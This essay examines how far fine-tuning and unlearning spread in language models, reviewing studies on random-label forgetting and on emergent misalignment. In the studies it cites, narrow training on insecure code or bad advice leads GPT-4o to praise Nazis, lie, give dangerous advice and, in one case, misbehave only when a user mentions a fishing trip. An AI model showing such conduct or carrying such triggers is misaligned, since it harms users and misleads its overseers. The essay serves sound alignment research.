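Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, looked for the same kind of gap in skills. They turned 21 tasks, such as judging grammar and answering science questions, into choices between two answers. For each task they took Llama-2-7B through three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on up to 1,000 questions with the right answers.
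2. Fine-tune it again on the same questions, but pick the "right" answer at random each time.
3. Test it on new questions from the same task.

A model that had lost the skill would get half of the new questions right. The researchers measured how much of the skill above guessing had gone:

$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy after step 1} - \text{accuracy after step 2}}{\text{accuracy after step 1} - 0.5}$$

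If accuracy falls from 95% to 55%, the ratio is $0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89$. If it falls from 56% to 55%, the final accuracy is the same but the ratio is only 0.17.

The models learned to give nearly random answers to the training questions. On new questions, the effect depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Accuracy on new questions after step 2 |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50% |
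| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 50% |
| Harder school science questions (ARC Challenge) | 50% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 69% |
| Recognizing toxic statements (ToxiGen) | 77% |
| Easier school science questions (ARC Easy) | 86% |

The two sets of science questions test similar competence but are at opposite ends of the table. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern across all the tasks, and two other measures predicted it only weakly. Failure spread further when the model had been less confident in the right answers, and when its activations for a task's questions were more alike. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas take varied activations as a sign that a task is broad, so the second result is more evidence that breadth matters.

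ARC Easy questions depend on many separate facts, and a model can be wrong about photosynthesis without being wrong about magnets. Judging grammar is closer to a single skill, so one change could ruin all of it. This difference might explain the ARC Easy result, but ARC Challenge also depends on separate facts, and the model's accuracy on it fell to the level of guessing. If the explanation were right, removal would spread through a skill but not through a collection of facts, which is the reverse of what we would expect from many-track dispositions.

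The tasks at 50% may not show a lost skill either. The researchers stopped training as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so some of these scores could be momentary lows. Training on random answers to science questions also made the model guess on entailment tasks like RTE, while it kept answering other science questions correctly. In general, how far accuracy fell depended more on the task being tested than on the task the model had been trained to fail. Linear probes could still pick out the right answers from the model's activations about as well as before, even on tasks where it now guessed. The training seems to have disturbed how the model gave its answers, more for some kinds of question than for others, and left the skill largely intact.

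### From insecure code to bad conduct in general

Tendencies can spread much further from a few examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means malicious or harmful conduct.

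Betley's team also trained one comparison model on secure code written for the same requests, and another on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause the spread, which seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

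In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Random science answers, by contrast, often didn't affect even the next science question.

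To explain the spread, they looked for directions in GPT-4o's activations that had become more active. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. Adding one of these directions, which they called a "toxic persona", to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations made them behave better. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how researchers can also compute a direction for a chosen trait, such as flattery, by the same subtraction of averages that Du and colleagues used for truthfulness. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), such directions control simple traits well and whole identities less well.

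Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models. Adding a single direction made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they traced the important directions back to pretraining text, they found stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, the effects of narrow training spread because it strengthens a character the model already had, so the 6,000 examples don't have to teach the model each kind of bad conduct.

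The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training earlier usually prevented it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misconduct carried over easily from one subject to another, but much less from one kind of task to another. The explanation is also disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists two alternatives to the persona explanation, one based on the intentions implied by the training data and the other on the training process itself.

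Models can also learn a fairly narrow tendency if the training data shows where it stops. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. This is close to the imagined habit of insulting only users who mention trains.

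### Whether good conduct spreads as easily

A developer who wants to remove a tendency needs the correction to spread as widely as the tendency did. Two OpenAI studies suggest that it does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, even when the examples came from an unrelated subject. Later, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for honesty, openness to correction and similar traits in realistic conversations. It did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other benchmarks. When they used only conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating outside health.

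A model can seem corrected on standard questions but still misbehave on prompts that resemble the examples that taught it to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Almost none of its answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code examples, the rate was still small, at 0.41%, but about ten times as high. The rate under the coding prompt was much higher when they mixed the two kinds of data instead of training on them in turn. With 90% insecure code in the mix, 25% of answers under that prompt were misaligned, compared with under 0.4% of answers to ordinary prompts.

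The speed of the correction may be misleading too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 examples of safe financial advice and then seem to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

All these corrections undid something that fine-tuning had recently added, which is probably easier than removing a tendency from pretraining. Toxicity is a better test because models learn it in pretraining. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English examples alone reduced toxic output in 17 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Russian. The proposed explanation is that the model's toxic value vectors, like those Lee and colleagues found in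 GPT-2, promote abusive words in several languages at once. A developer can therefore weaken a pretrained tendency far beyond the training examples, though these results don't show that toxicity was eliminated in any language.

### Taking something out and putting something in

The experiments differ both in what was removed and in what the models learned during unlearning, so we can't conclude from them that removal spreads through tendencies and not through facts. A model trained on harmless conversations learns how to behave and can apply that to a new situation. A model trained by gradient ascent on a sentence about Camila's child learns only what not to say, and one trained on random answers learns no general rule, except perhaps to guess. The researchers in effect removed the bad tendencies by training in good ones, so it isn't surprising that the correction spread in much the same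 way as the misconduct.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which compares editing facts with unlearning them, fits this explanation. The researchers arranged facts in four school subjects as trees, from broad concepts down to particular cases, and changed facts at different levels in 13 models. Editing, which replaces a fact, tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same. Unlearning tended not to spread far enough, leaving related questions unaffected. Spreading too far accounted for 35% of the observed failures under editing and 15% under unlearning. Forgetting too little accounted for 20% under editing and 35% under unlearning. The comparison isn't clean, because the researchers used only one method of each kind and their version of unlearning also trained the model to keep a rewritten fact.

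Removing a disposition can also affect behavior beyond the examples used. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that when a model unlearned refusal on one topic, its behavior changed on other topics, roughly in proportion to how much the topics overlapped in its activations. But refusing less is also a behavior the model can learn. A fair comparison would test both suppression and replacement on both dispositions and facts. For example, researchers could lower the probability of insults without training the model on polite replies, replace a fact with a false one in many contexts, and measure how far each change spreads.

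### Facts have many tracks too

Ryle explained skill as a many-track disposition, meaning one that shows itself in many kinds of behaviour, but the number of tracks doesn't separate skills from facts in these experiments. Stalnaker's account of belief implies that knowledge of a fact can also show itself in endlessly many kinds of behaviour, because the fact can combine with anything else that a person knows. The multi-hop results show the same in language models, where a fact that a model won't state can still affect its other answers. Ryle could easily accept this, since he treated belief as a many-track disposition too, but he needs another way to separate skills from facts.

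The effects of a fact and the effects of a disposition seem to be connected in different ways. What follows from a fact depends on logic and on the model's other knowledge, so a tester can work out in advance where the fact should show. Insecure code and praise for Nazis have no logical connection, but they go together because the model learned from human writing that the same sort of character might do both. Testers can find such connections only by testing for them. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the spread is uneven, and that narrow training shifts the model's activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on the unrelated questions used to test it. This similarity helps explain why the misconduct appears on those questions, though no tester could have predicted it from the content of the code.

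An intellectualist could explain emergent misalignment as a case of knowledge: the model may have concluded from the insecure code that it was a malicious assistant, and acted accordingly. The comparison model whose users asked for insecure code supports this reading, because the same code then implied nothing bad about the assistant. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that a GPT-4.1 model trained on such requests misbehaved in 7.1% of answers when the questions resembled its training prompts. And a direction that makes a model malicious could equally represent a belief about itself or an inclination with no belief behind it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that directions linked to being a helpful assistant had become less active in the misaligned models, and that strengthening some of them restored good behaviour. This complicates both readings,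 because the models may have partly lost a helpful character as well as gained a malicious one.

The most useful evidence for the view that toxicity is a tendency rather than knowledge comes from results on truthfulness. The models that Betley's team trained on insecure code scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, it scored about as well as the original GPT-4o. Those conversations are unlikely to have retaught the model the answers, so the insecure code had probably made it less inclined to give them while leaving its knowledge intact. A lower TruthfulQA score after unlearning may therefore show only that a model has become less truthful, not that it has lost knowledge.
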